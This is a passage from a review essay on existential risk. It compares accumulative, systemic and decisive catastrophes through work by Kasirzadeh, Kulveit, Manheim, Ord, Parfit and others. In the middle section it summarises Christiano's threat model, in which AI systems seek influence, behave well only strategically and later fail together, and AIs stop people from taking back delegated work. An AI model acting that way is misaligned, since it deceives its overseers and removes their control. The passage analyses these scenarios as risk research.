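We can judge whether the attack is a trigger or a decisive event by comparing its effect on a healthy world with its effect on the weakened world of 2040. Suppose a healthy world would have a 1% chance of never recovering, and the weakened world a 10% chance. The earlier harms would then account for nine-tenths of the risk from the attack, and it would make sense to call the catastrophe accumulative. If the chances were 9% and 10%, the attack would be almost as dangerous without the earlier harms. Kasirzadeh doesn't make this comparison, so her scenario fits either description.

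She describes the attack as the culmination of years of escalating cyberattacks, so the earlier harms also strengthen the attackers while society grows weaker. A government could therefore reduce the danger by securing household devices, even if it did nothing to restore public trust.

### Sudden or gradual, extinction or misery

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have estimated the danger from AI by listing ways humanity might survive it. Technical progress might stall, societies might ban further development, AI systems might share human values, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in a commentary that their model leaves out both Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk and a future in which AI systems compete with people for resources until the average human life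 is so poor that the outcome is as bad as extinction.

Vredenburgh's main example of accumulative risk is a financial crisis. During decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the failures that might have led to stricter rules did not happen. The system seemed sturdy until reserves fell so low that a shock could bring it down. She concludes that even if technical progress in AI stalled tomorrow, people could go on installing existing systems throughout the economy and government, and the institutions that came to depend on them could keep getting weaker. The example is better evidence for hidden fragility than for permanent collapse, since economies recover from financial crises.

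In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that Vredenburgh's two distinctions are independent. A decisive event could leave people alive but miserable, for example if a sudden nuclear escalation caused a nuclear winter in which survivors barely had enough to eat. An accumulative process could end in extinction, because AIs might slowly gather power "and only then destroy humanity all at once". The table adds the two more familiar combinations.

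| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An ASI kills everyone soon after its creation | AIs gather power slowly, then destroy humanity at once |
| Lasting low welfare | A sudden nuclear escalation leaves survivors at subsistence | AIs take a growing share of resources until human lives become very poor |

The slow build-up of AI power shows that risks don't divide simply into gradual and sudden ones, but it doesn't quite fit Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk. In her hypothesis, damage accumulates and weakens society until a modest trigger can cause collapse. When AIs accumulate power instead, catastrophe requires neither a weakened society nor a modest trigger, and society might seem healthy and prosperous until the day it ends.

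Kasirzadeh makes the distinction between accumulative and decisive risk less clear when she compares accumulative risk to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as her example of a decisive risk. Both descriptions are reasonable, because countries build the weapons over decades and could fire them within hours. "Gradual" may describe how a danger builds up, how the disaster unfolds, or how long the losses last, so writers who use the word need to say which they mean.

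Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that lasting misery is likely. They think people would probably live reasonably well if they controlled AIs or the two coexisted peacefully, and that if AIs controlled people, welfare would stay low in the long term only if the AIs intended it. Competition for resources would not explain it, because AIs that gained by pushing people down to subsistence would presumably gain by pushing them below it. The argument assumes that whoever is in control chooses the outcome, but other writers describe futures in which people lose control and nobody plans what happens to them.

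### Losing control without a collapse

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described such a future in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of the essay, he expects AI to improve much faster at tasks where success is easy to measure than at tasks where it is not, and institutions to rely on it anyway. For example, an AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because it can check whether the person did, but it cannot learn in the same way how to help that person decide whether the candidate would be good for society, because nobody can easily measure success.

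The measures would then gradually stop reflecting what people care about. A police force might lower the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. For a while people could notice these problems and correct the measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated to understand. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would feel that something had gone wrong even as they got richer, and experts would disagree in good faith about whether things were getting worse. Human influence over the future would fade without any clear moment of failure, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

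In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course. He compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees who do almost all the work. Once people had delegated that much, they would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop them from taking the work back.

The second part of Christiano's essay describes a sudden collapse. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only because good behaviour brings them more of it. These systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate if so many were in use that people could not recover if they all failed together. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems fail and the disruption makes others fail too. He also warns that if people are good at fixing small failures,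 they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

This resembles Kasirzadeh's blackout, but it explains why society would not recover. The influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards, and people would probably be unable to get rid of them. But this explanation requires AI systems to have aims of their own, an assumption that Kasirzadeh's hypothesis doesn't need.

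Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment that requires neither a collapse nor influence-seeking AI. In their account, economies, cultures and governments serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these institutions cannot function without people. They argue that this dependence matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A state needs workers to tax, so it has an interest in educating them. Even a dictator needs human guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

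AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens one decision at a time. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human soldiers may fear a rival that has automated its army. Young people have less reason to learn a skill if they expect AI to master it soon, which makes employers more likely to turn to AI. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early prosperity might not last. Once taxes on AI profits fund the state and machines keep order, the government can ignore its citizens with little risk to itself because, even if they still vote, they can no longer withhold anything it needs.

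The paper's best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and are often less accountable to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Norway is one exception, having earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the oil income can last. But no state, even one rich in oil, has yet been able to do without human officials, police and workers, so history gives only indirect evidence of how a state that needed none of them would act.

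Kulveit and colleagues think that absolute disempowerment could follow if AI companies outbid people for necessities such as land and energy, or if markets stopped supplying goods that only people want. This answers the claim by Cappelen and colleagues that AIs would have to intend human misery, because in this scenario prices would cause it. The misery might not last, though, because the same competition could go on to kill people. Andrew Critch, a researcher whom the paper quotes, expects roughly that. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, a personal judgment not derived from a model.

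### Whether people would notice and stop it

One objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would see it happening and act together to stop it, since they would start out with votes, property and control of the police. Kulveit and colleagues reply that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. For example, people might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion, and success would give them more to spend.

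They add that a remedy can replace one dependence with another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. This is a strong argument that redistribution alone wouldn't solve the problem. It is a weaker argument that disempowerment would be permanent, because it doesn't show that people would lose their leverage before they thought to use it.

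Jedlička disputes this point in both Kulveit's scenario and Kasirzadeh's. He argues that new technologies have repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. AI often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and welfare systems differ, which would make a uniform global loss of control unlikely.

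Jedlička's complaint that the scenarios include only harmful feedback is a little too broad in Kasirzadeh's case, because she discusses a system's capacity to correct itself and assumes that this capacity declines. In her surveillance example, people resist and the government responds with more surveillance. It would be fairer to criticize her for never showing why resistance would fail so consistently.

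The history of resistance also gives him less support than he needs. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether unrest over automation could lead to a ban on AI. They say they know of no good example of labour unrest producing a permanent ban, though they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, and that a country which bans AI gives the others an economic advantage. Resistance can succeed without a ban, by winning regulation or a share of the profits, but international competition would make those measures harder to maintain too.

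Formal models could help settle how much correction is enough, and a few have begun to appear. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) expresses the central feedback loop of Kulveit and colleagues mathematically, treating a person's reliance on AI advice as a variable that changes over time. It models an individual, so it cannot show whether voters and institutions would respond in time.

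*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses another model, in which people let AI do their thinking and stop adding to the shared knowledge that both they and the AI depend on. In that model, knowledge collapses only if people reduce their own effort enough as AI takes over, and the model's creators did not measure how much people do so. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which *Cognitive Commons* considers increasingly hard to defend. The paper still considers the risk real, and thinks institutions can largely decide whether the collapse happens.

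Jedlička does not rule out gradual disempowerment, and he warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they often have before. He expects serious and possibly violent conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or freedom to it. A revolt might stop the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it might also weaken a society further and leave it less able to survive the kind of shock that Kasirzadeh fears.

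## The view that interdependence makes civilization fragile

Kasirzadeh and Jedlička describe how AI might weaken a society that was reasonably sound beforehand. Other researchers argue that modern civilization is becoming fragile anyway, because its parts depend so heavily on one another. On this view, catastrophe doesn't require anyone to misuse a technology or any single technology to be dangerous. Farms, for example, come to depend on satellite navigation, computer chips and remote servers, each of which depends on its own suppliers. Eventually, an ordinary accident somewhere in the chain can do severe damage.

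### What makes a society vulnerable

Liu and colleagues took the three terms of their risk formula from disaster research. An earthquake (the hazard) threatens a city only if the city has weak buildings or institutions (the vulnerability) and lies in an earthquake zone (the exposure).

For a few hazards, the last two terms hardly matter. If a physics experiment made this part of space uninhabitable, no building code or emergency service would help. Liu and colleagues are more interested in the opposite case, in which a society is so vulnerable that a minor event, or many events too small to notice, could ruin it. They write this case as

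Existential risk = hazard × existential vulnerability × exposure

The word "existential" now describes how vulnerable the society is, rather than the event itself. This makes it easy to see how a society could be that vulnerable, but it cannot show that any real society is.

Most of the paper sorts vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise. Some come with being human or living on Earth. Others come from inaction, careless action or deliberate choice. For vulnerabilities, these three match the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

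| Origin | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Human existence | People need food, water and air almost continuously | People live on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Failure to act, or an indirect link | Governments have not invested in foods that could replace crops after a volcanic winter | Fishing fleets take more than fish stocks can replace |
| Careless action, or a direct link | Computers worldwide use chips with the same security flaws | Farmers and loggers clear forests |
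| Deliberate choice | Intelligence services leave known software flaws open so that they can exploit them | States keep nuclear weapons to deter one another |

Vulnerabilities of omission and negligence can lie in what people build, in their institutions or in their culture. For example, a public may distrust the authorities so much that it ignores them in an emergency. This classification is meant to show where law and policy can help. They can't remove some vulnerabilities, such as people's need for air, but a government can address others, for example by ordering its intelligence service to report software flaws.

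People often have reasons to leave a known danger in place. The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, even though warning systems make mistakes, because missiles that could never be launched would not deter anyone. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans on a site it knew to be unsafe. People had reasons of history and identity to return, and survival was only one of several considerations.

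Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. The paper counts overfishing as indirect exposure and deforestation as direct, though both are side effects of producing something people want. It also lists both nuclear launch policy and greeting customs that spread disease, without estimating how much either adds to the risk. Liu and colleagues call their work an early, tentative step, and they warn that attempts to reduce one vulnerability may create another. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, for example, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents.

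### How a local failure becomes a global one

A crop failure in one region becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads it. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle, Martin Rees and three others, therefore examines how harm spreads separately from which system fails. Dust and toxins can travel on wind and ocean currents. Human networks such as airlines and the internet carry people, goods and data. Replicators, such as viruses, computer worms and even ideas, copy themselves as they spread. These mechanisms are most dangerous in combination, as when a virus reaches an international airport.

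Avin and colleagues sort the systems people depend on into levels. The lowest level consists of physical conditions such as a stable climate, followed by the workings of cells and organs, then ecosystems, and finally food supply, health care and utilities. Failures at the lower levels kill people directly. The higher levels keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks.

The last part of the classification covers failures of prevention, which can occur among individuals, within institutions or between countries. A pandemic that begins because a government underfunded animal disease monitoring may spread exactly like one that escapes from a laboratory, but preventing them requires different measures. The paper's real-world example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting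 it, and people moved between jobs in the industry and at the regulator. The hazard was an earthquake and tsunami, but the regulator's conflict of interest had left the country less prepared.

In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019), Karin Kuhlemann argued that researchers pay so little attention to dangers of this kind because of the dangers' complexity, people's cognitive biases and a failure of imagination. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters and effective altruists, summarizes her contrast between "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, and "unsexy" ones, which cross disciplines and build up so slowly that people adjust their idea of what is normal. Unsexy risks come mainly from everyday behaviour, so reducing them may require social change. Her leading example of an unsexy risk is overpopulation.

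In a talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann suggested that unsexy risks may be far more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones. Her distinction can explain why people neglect a danger, but neglect doesn't show that the danger is large. Interdependence fits neither type, because it grows slowly and belongs to no single discipline, like an unsexy risk, but comes from advanced technology and could end in a sudden failure, like a sexy one.

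### Harmless technologies and a fragile whole

The risk researcher David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that technologies that are harmless individually can together cause civilization to collapse. In terms of Bostrom's urn of inventions, enough white and gray balls could have the same effect as a black one. Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become more fragile until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

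Manheim's main example is farming. A family farm once needed a blacksmith, draft animals and the family's own labour. It could fail if it lost any of these, but the family could often borrow from a neighbour, because nearby farms rarely had trouble at the same time. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialized chips and software that runs on distant servers. If the servers failed, a dairy farmer might not know what feed was in stock or how much the farm usually ordered, and thousands of other farmers could have the same problem that day. Manheim thinks this risk is probably not yet critical, but that dependence is growing and farmers can lose the ability to use older methods.

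Taken literally, the hypothesis is hard to disprove, because any constant yearly risk adds up to a near certainty over enough time, as in Sotos's model. The more interesting claim is that the yearly risk rises as technology develops. Manheim gives reasons to expect this but no rate, so we can't tell from the hypothesis whether to expect catastrophe in decades or millennia.

The first three conditions in the table concern fragility in individual systems, and he says the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. The other three must also hold for fragility to cause a general collapse. He doesn't list what would refute these three, but it follows from how he defines them.

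| Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| New technology keeps making at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, more efficient but less resilient | New technology favours robustness in every critical system |
| Economic growth keeps absorbing people's effort, which leaves little to spare for safety | Resources become so plentiful that robustness is easy to afford, and competition does not use up the surplus |
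| Weaknesses are hard to find, so some failures come as a surprise | Engineers can find weaknesses cheaply enough to guard against each one |
| Complex systems have no simpler replacement | People keep older equipment and skills and can return to them |
| Failures are so rare that systems grow too complex to maintain or replace before one occurs | Failures occur early enough to keep complexity in check |
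| One failure sets off others, or many systems share a single point of failure | Systems fail independently and the damage stays local |

Manheim's evidence that people cannot easily go back to older technology comes largely from computing. Old programs often run on a new computer only through an emulator, which depends on the new system, and the old hardware is hard to make again because manufacturers have scrapped the production lines. Serious security flaws can also survive for years through many versions of a program. By the time anyone finds one, society may be four or five steps past the last safe design.

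These examples show that going back is expensive, but not that it is impossible. Manufacturers don't revive old production lines because few customers would pay for the product. They would have much stronger reasons to try if the new systems stopped working for good, but they might then lack the parts, power or staff.

### Why a shared supplier defeats backups

Manheim uses a simple model to show why large systems can be less reliable than their parts. Suppose that a system needs all of its N components, that they fail independently, and that Fᵢ is the chance that component i fails. The system works only if every component works, so its chance of failure is

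1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

where ∏ means that the terms for all the components are multiplied together. If there are 100 components and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that they all work is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The system therefore fails in about 9.5% of years. That is a little less than the 10% that comes from adding up the hundred separate chances, but it is almost a hundred times the failure rate of any one component.

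Backups reduce the risk if they are independent. If every component has one backup, the chance that a component and its backup both fail in the same year is 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million, and the risk for the whole system falls to about 0.01%.

Now suppose that all the components and backups rely on the same supplier, which fails in 0.05% of years. The risk rises to about 0.06%, and the supplier accounts for five-sixths of it. Adding a second backup for every component would barely help, because the total could not fall below the supplier's 0.05%. An engineer who didn't know about the supplier would underestimate the risk by a factor of six.

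Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several parts fail at once because they depend on the same thing. In 2011, car manufacturers that had tried to protect themselves against component shortages discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami in Japan had shut down. Manheim also cites a study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12% to 13% of the firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

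A common cause of failure can be a design technique rather than a company or a factory. Many processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them in advance. All processors that used this technique turned out to have closely related weaknesses, a family of security flaws known as Spectre. Buying chips from two manufacturers would not have protected a customer if both used the technique.

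The pigment case is good evidence that firms can miss a shared dependence even when they are looking for it. It is much weaker evidence that shared dependence could bring down a civilization, because cars work without metallic paint. The danger from a common cause depends on how badly people need the product and how long it would take to replace. The formula leaves out both factors, because it treats every component as essential and allows no time for repairs. Manheim acknowledges that real dependencies are more complicated, but says that more detailed models of interdependent networks show the same trend.

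### How the global system creates and amplifies risk

The most developed version of this view is in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), written by twelve researchers, many of them at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper keeps hazard and vulnerability as categories but treats exposure as part of vulnerability, because the same connections can make a society vulnerable and widen its exposure, as when airlines turn a local outbreak into a pandemic.

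One of two additions to the older formula is amplification, the process by which a shock does far more harm than its direct impact. Amplification happens only after something has gone wrong, unlike vulnerability, which is a lasting property of a society. The container ship *Ever Given* cost billions of dollars in lost trade when it blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. People's responses can amplify a shock too. If food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further.

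The other addition is latent risk, which can build up in a society but stays dormant until conditions change, such as when another disaster strikes. Suppose governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The scheme might work well for decades, but if a war or an economic collapse stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly.

Liu and colleagues define a hazard as an external source of danger, but Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that many of the worst hazards, including nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, come from inside the global system. Companies and governments create them because doing so brings them wealth or security, while the danger falls on everyone.

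Arnscheidt and colleagues believe that vulnerability is increasing for three reasons. The world is more connected. Air travel, for instance, grew from 2 billion passengers in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. It is less diverse, with a few species of grain, a few companies and a few countries supplying much of its food. And most people now depend for their survival on industrial farming and other technologies that no individual fully understands.

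Each trend also brings benefits, and the paper uses a borrowed thought experiment about ladders to explain the trade-off. If someone ties together 100 ladders that are leaning against a wall, each one is much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. Suppose a storm has a 1% chance of knocking over each untied ladder, while one storm in a thousand would bring down the tied row. Untied, one ladder falls per storm on average, and there is practically no chance of losing all 100. Tied, the average loss drops to a tenth of a ladder per storm, but all 100 could now fall at once. Global trade may similarly save lives in most years by relieving local famines with food from elsewhere, while making a worldwide shortage more likely.

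Arnscheidt and colleagues think the three trends have made a global catastrophe more likely overall, but this is a judgment, since they don't calculate the likelihood. They say the system is too complex for researchers to list all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. They also admit that talk of a "global system" can hide who is responsible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide emitted so far. For these dangers, dealing with a few powerful actors might do more good than redesigning the connections between everyone else.

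### Whether engineers and firms can keep up

Computer networks are an obvious counterexample to the claim that complexity makes systems fragile. They are large and complex, and they keep running even though individual computers in them fail all the time. Manheim accepts this, but he points out that engineers designed these networks to be robust, and he sees no reason to expect robustness in systems that nobody designed that way.

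He adds that designers protect a system against the faults they expect and try to reach a planned level of reliability with as few backups as possible, which leaves little to spare when something unexpected happens. He contrasts this with ecosystems, where several different species may do the same job, so a disease that kills one leaves the others. Engineers usually install a backup that is nearly identical to the original and may have the same flaw. Programmers go further and merge duplicate pieces of code into one, which makes mistakes rarer but means that each mistake affects every program that uses the shared code.

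This is a fair warning about networks, but the counterexample still weakens the hypothesis somewhat. If people can build a robust system on that scale when they want to, technology itself does not make fragility inevitable. The remaining question is whether people will want to make every important system robust, and pay for it.

Critics can reply that firms have good reason to pay, because outages cost them money and show them what to fix. Cooke describes research on "high-reliability organizations", such as air traffic control systems and nuclear power plants, which search constantly for small problems and learn from them. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued in his Normal Accident Theory that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect one another in many ways and have little slack between them, because small faults combine in ways that operators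 cannot foresee. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding parts that can fail or by making staff complacent. Cooke notes that other scholars have called the theory vague, hard to test and too fatalistic.

Manheim's main reply is that resilience is a public good, meaning that it benefits many people who don't pay for it. For example, a firm might face a 1% chance each year of an outage that would cost it $10 million and everyone else $90 million. A backup system that prevented the outage would save society an average of $1 million a year but save the firm only $100,000. If the backup cost $300,000 a year, the firm would lose money by buying it even though society as a whole would gain. This gap is wider for the largest disasters, because a firm can't lose more than it has, however much its failure harms others. Firms may therefore learn a great deal from outages and still invest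 too little in resilience.

He also argues that moderate spending on safety can be dangerous. It makes failures rarer without eliminating them, so firms have longer to build new systems on top of a hidden weakness before it shows. When the failure comes, it affects a larger and more tightly connected system. Automation may make this worse by removing people who could have noticed the problem and improvised.

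The public-good argument is the strongest of these replies because it explains why sensible firms would leave a known problem unsolved. But it supports the prediction of underinvestment much better than the prediction of collapse. Governments pay for other public goods, and they could pay for this one by maintaining backups of critical infrastructure and dividing networks into sections that can run alone. The argument about rare failures is more speculative. Some widely shared services do fail in small ways that warn firms. Manheim himself mentions an outage at Salesforce, whose software many businesses use to manage their customers, that briefly halted sales work across several industries.

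### A failed service and a lost species

Even if critics are wrong about engineers and firms, the collapse of modern services would not necessarily threaten humanity's survival. The levels that Avin and colleagues describe help explain why. Losing electricity and industrial farming could kill an enormous number of people, because today's population depends on them. But it would not make the air unbreathable or the soil barren, and a smaller population would need less food. Farmers who still grow crops with hand tools and saved seed would lose much less than city dwellers.

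Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on both the 2018 classification and the 2025 framework, wrote *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the evidence. According to *What could go wrong?*, an overview of lists of catastrophes, he concludes that extinction is hard to cause because most disasters would spare some refuge. Parts of Australia, for example, would probably remain habitable after a supervolcanic eruption. He worries more that failures of power and food supplies would cascade, and that the chaos would leave people less able to survive the next disaster.

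Manheim replies to this objection that civilization may be unable to return to simpler methods once it has lost the equipment and skills. This would deepen a collapse, but he doesn't show that survivors could never relearn what they had lost. He also concludes only that there is a significant and growing risk of "global catastrophe", which is a more modest claim than his hypothesis.

Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a better explanation of how a collapse might become permanent. People have already burned most of the easily reached coal, oil and gas, so survivors might lack the cheap energy that powered the first industrial revolution. Scattered groups might also shrink until too small to cooperate effectively, and then die out. The paper calls complete extinction "a high bar" and describes all reasoning about life after a collapse as speculative. It also notes that survivors could take metal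 from the ruins of cities, an advantage over their ancestors, who had to mine it.

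## The view that single decisive events matter most

If people can rebuild after almost any disaster, the greatest danger may come from the few events that would make recovery impossible. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) makes one of the best-known cases for concentrating on those events. He sets aside disasters from which humanity could recover, even a new dark age. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, up from about one in a hundred in the twentieth century. His estimates for separate causes include one in ten for AI that does not share human aims, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. These are personal judgments, which he says are imprecise and open to revision.

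### What makes a catastrophe decisive

Kasirzadeh quotes a passage from the same year in which Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad ...". An existential catastrophe, he adds, must be "the decisive moment of human history". A post for the research group Convergence Analysis collects passages from *The Precipice* in which Ord also counts disasters that unfold over centuries and dates them by the point of no return. If people warmed the planet so much this century that a later collapse became unavoidable, the existential catastrophe would have happened this century, even if nobody noticed at the time.

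Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could mean extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. He also includes futures in which nothing visibly goes wrong. He compares a civilization that permanently gives up technological progress to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child may not suffer that day, but may have lost most of what its life could have been.

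Any irreversible decline, however slow, has a last moment at which people could have stopped it. Defining that moment as the decisive event doesn't show that one large shock caused the decline, so the definition is less informative than it first appears. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several possible definitions of existential catastrophe and finds no uniform usage. The more useful part of Ord's case is his prediction about how new technologies will go wrong.

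Ord makes that prediction by comparing nuclear weapons with climate change. Nuclear weapons came from a sudden breakthrough, a handful of governments control them, and they could destroy civilization within days. Billions of people each contribute a little to climate change, which is certain to do some harm, and the main uncertainty is how much. He expects biotechnology and AI to resemble nuclear weapons in their suddenness and in the small number of actors involved. Rees and Sotos would agree about the suddenness but expect many more people to have the means to cause a catastrophe.

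His main historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The captain had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, consented. On any of the three other submarines sent to Cuba, the agreement of these two officers would have been enough to fire it, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

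Ord estimates a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis as a whole would have escalated to nuclear war. The example shows that a disaster can come very close without decades of social decay, but not that humanity nearly died out. Ord warns against treating the chance of a nuclear war as the chance of the end of civilization, since many people might survive the war and rebuild.

The idea of one great disaster may also attract people for reasons unrelated to evidence. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, compare it to the ancient story in which one man, warned in advance, survives a flood that nearly destroys the world. They think such stories lead people to ask which disaster to fear most, but add that a resemblance to myth doesn't make an idea wrong.

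### How smaller harms count

Someone who worries mainly about decisive events can still care about smaller ones. Ord calls anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe a risk factor, and anything that lowers it a security factor. A war between great powers could be a risk factor even if most people survived it, because the governments fighting it might build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating to control them.

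He borrowed the idea from public health. Doctors can divide deaths by their immediate cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but they can also ask how many deaths of all kinds would disappear if nobody smoked. Let X be an existential catastrophe and F a great-power war. The contribution of F to the total risk is

Pr(X) − Pr(X | no F) = Pr(F) × [Pr(X | F) − Pr(X | no F)]

Suppose, only for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century, and that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 23% with such a war and 15% without one. The total risk is then 16.6%, of which the possibility of war contributes 1.6 percentage points, or about a tenth. Ord similarly guesses that eliminating the possibility of great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. This reduction would be well over a hundred times his estimate of the risk from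 all natural hazards combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Many of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario fit this scheme. If years of disinformation make governments less able to contain an engineered pathogen, disinformation is a risk factor and the pathogen is the decisive event. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari argues that a pandemic might not end humanity's future on its own, but that failures to prevent pandemics and reduce other risks could together cause a permanent collapse.

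The percentages need careful interpretation because the contributions of different factors overlap. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a society is badly weakened and somebody then releases a pathogen. Removing either condition would remove the whole risk, so each accounts for 100% of it. The figures therefore couldn't settle whether the catastrophe was accumulative or decisive, but they could help a government choose between the two remedies once it knew what each would cost.

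The scheme also requires probabilities that nobody has measured. Historians can count great-power wars, but they have no record of existential catastrophes to compare with them. Writers can therefore assign low probabilities to most social harms if they expect decisive events to dominate, or high ones if they expect slow decline, without contradicting the evidence.

### The value of the last survivors

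The usual argument for giving extinction special attention comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. He reasoned that civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion more, so extinction would prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could have.

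Nick Bostrom quantified the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for about a century, the future would contain 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million. Bostrom gave much larger figures for a future in which people settle other planets or live as computer programs.

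Parfit's ranking assumes that the survivors would probably recover. Let c be the chance that the surviving 1% would rebuild and go on to have the long future. A war that kills 99% of people then destroys a share 1 − c of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining c. If the future matters far more than the deaths in the war itself, killing the last 1% is worse than killing the first 99% only when c is above one half. It is nine times as bad if c is 90%, but if c is 10%, most of the loss has already happened when the first 99% die. Arnscheidt and colleagues worry that survivors would lack cheap fuel, which is a reason to lower c and so to treat a very severe collapse almost as seriously as extinction.

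Many philosophers reject the claim that human extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed 99% of people. Jan Narveson wrote in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, someone who is never born loses nothing, so killing the last 1%, about 80 million people today, would be a terrible crime but far less bad than killing the first 7.9 billion. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns similarly argued in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that causing extinction is wrong because it harms people who exist, for example through early death or distress at having no successors.

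Parfit had an answer to the view that only harm to particular people matters. Large policy choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, so two policies may lead to entirely different people being alive a century later. If a government depletes a resource and leaves later generations poor, those people can't complain that it made them worse off, because under the other policy they would never have existed. Most people still think the government did something wrong. This is a serious difficulty for those who, like Narveson, hold that view, but it doesn't show that failing to create happy people is as bad as killing them. Someone can think it wrong to give future people bad lives without thinking that centuries with no people would be a loss.

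Other critics agree that future people count but doubt that their lives would be good. If the future might contain enormous suffering, the value of preserving it is less certain, and preventing a permanent dictatorship might matter more than preventing extinction. Ord can accept much of this, since he already counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes.

Whether ordinary people consider extinction uniquely bad seems to depend on the future they imagine. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and extinction. Most of those given no further information saw the greater difference between the first two. When the researchers told others that humanity would have a very good future if it survived, most of them judged extinction uniquely bad. The experiment suggests that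 much of the disagreement comes from expectations about the future as well as from moral principle, though it doesn't show who is right.

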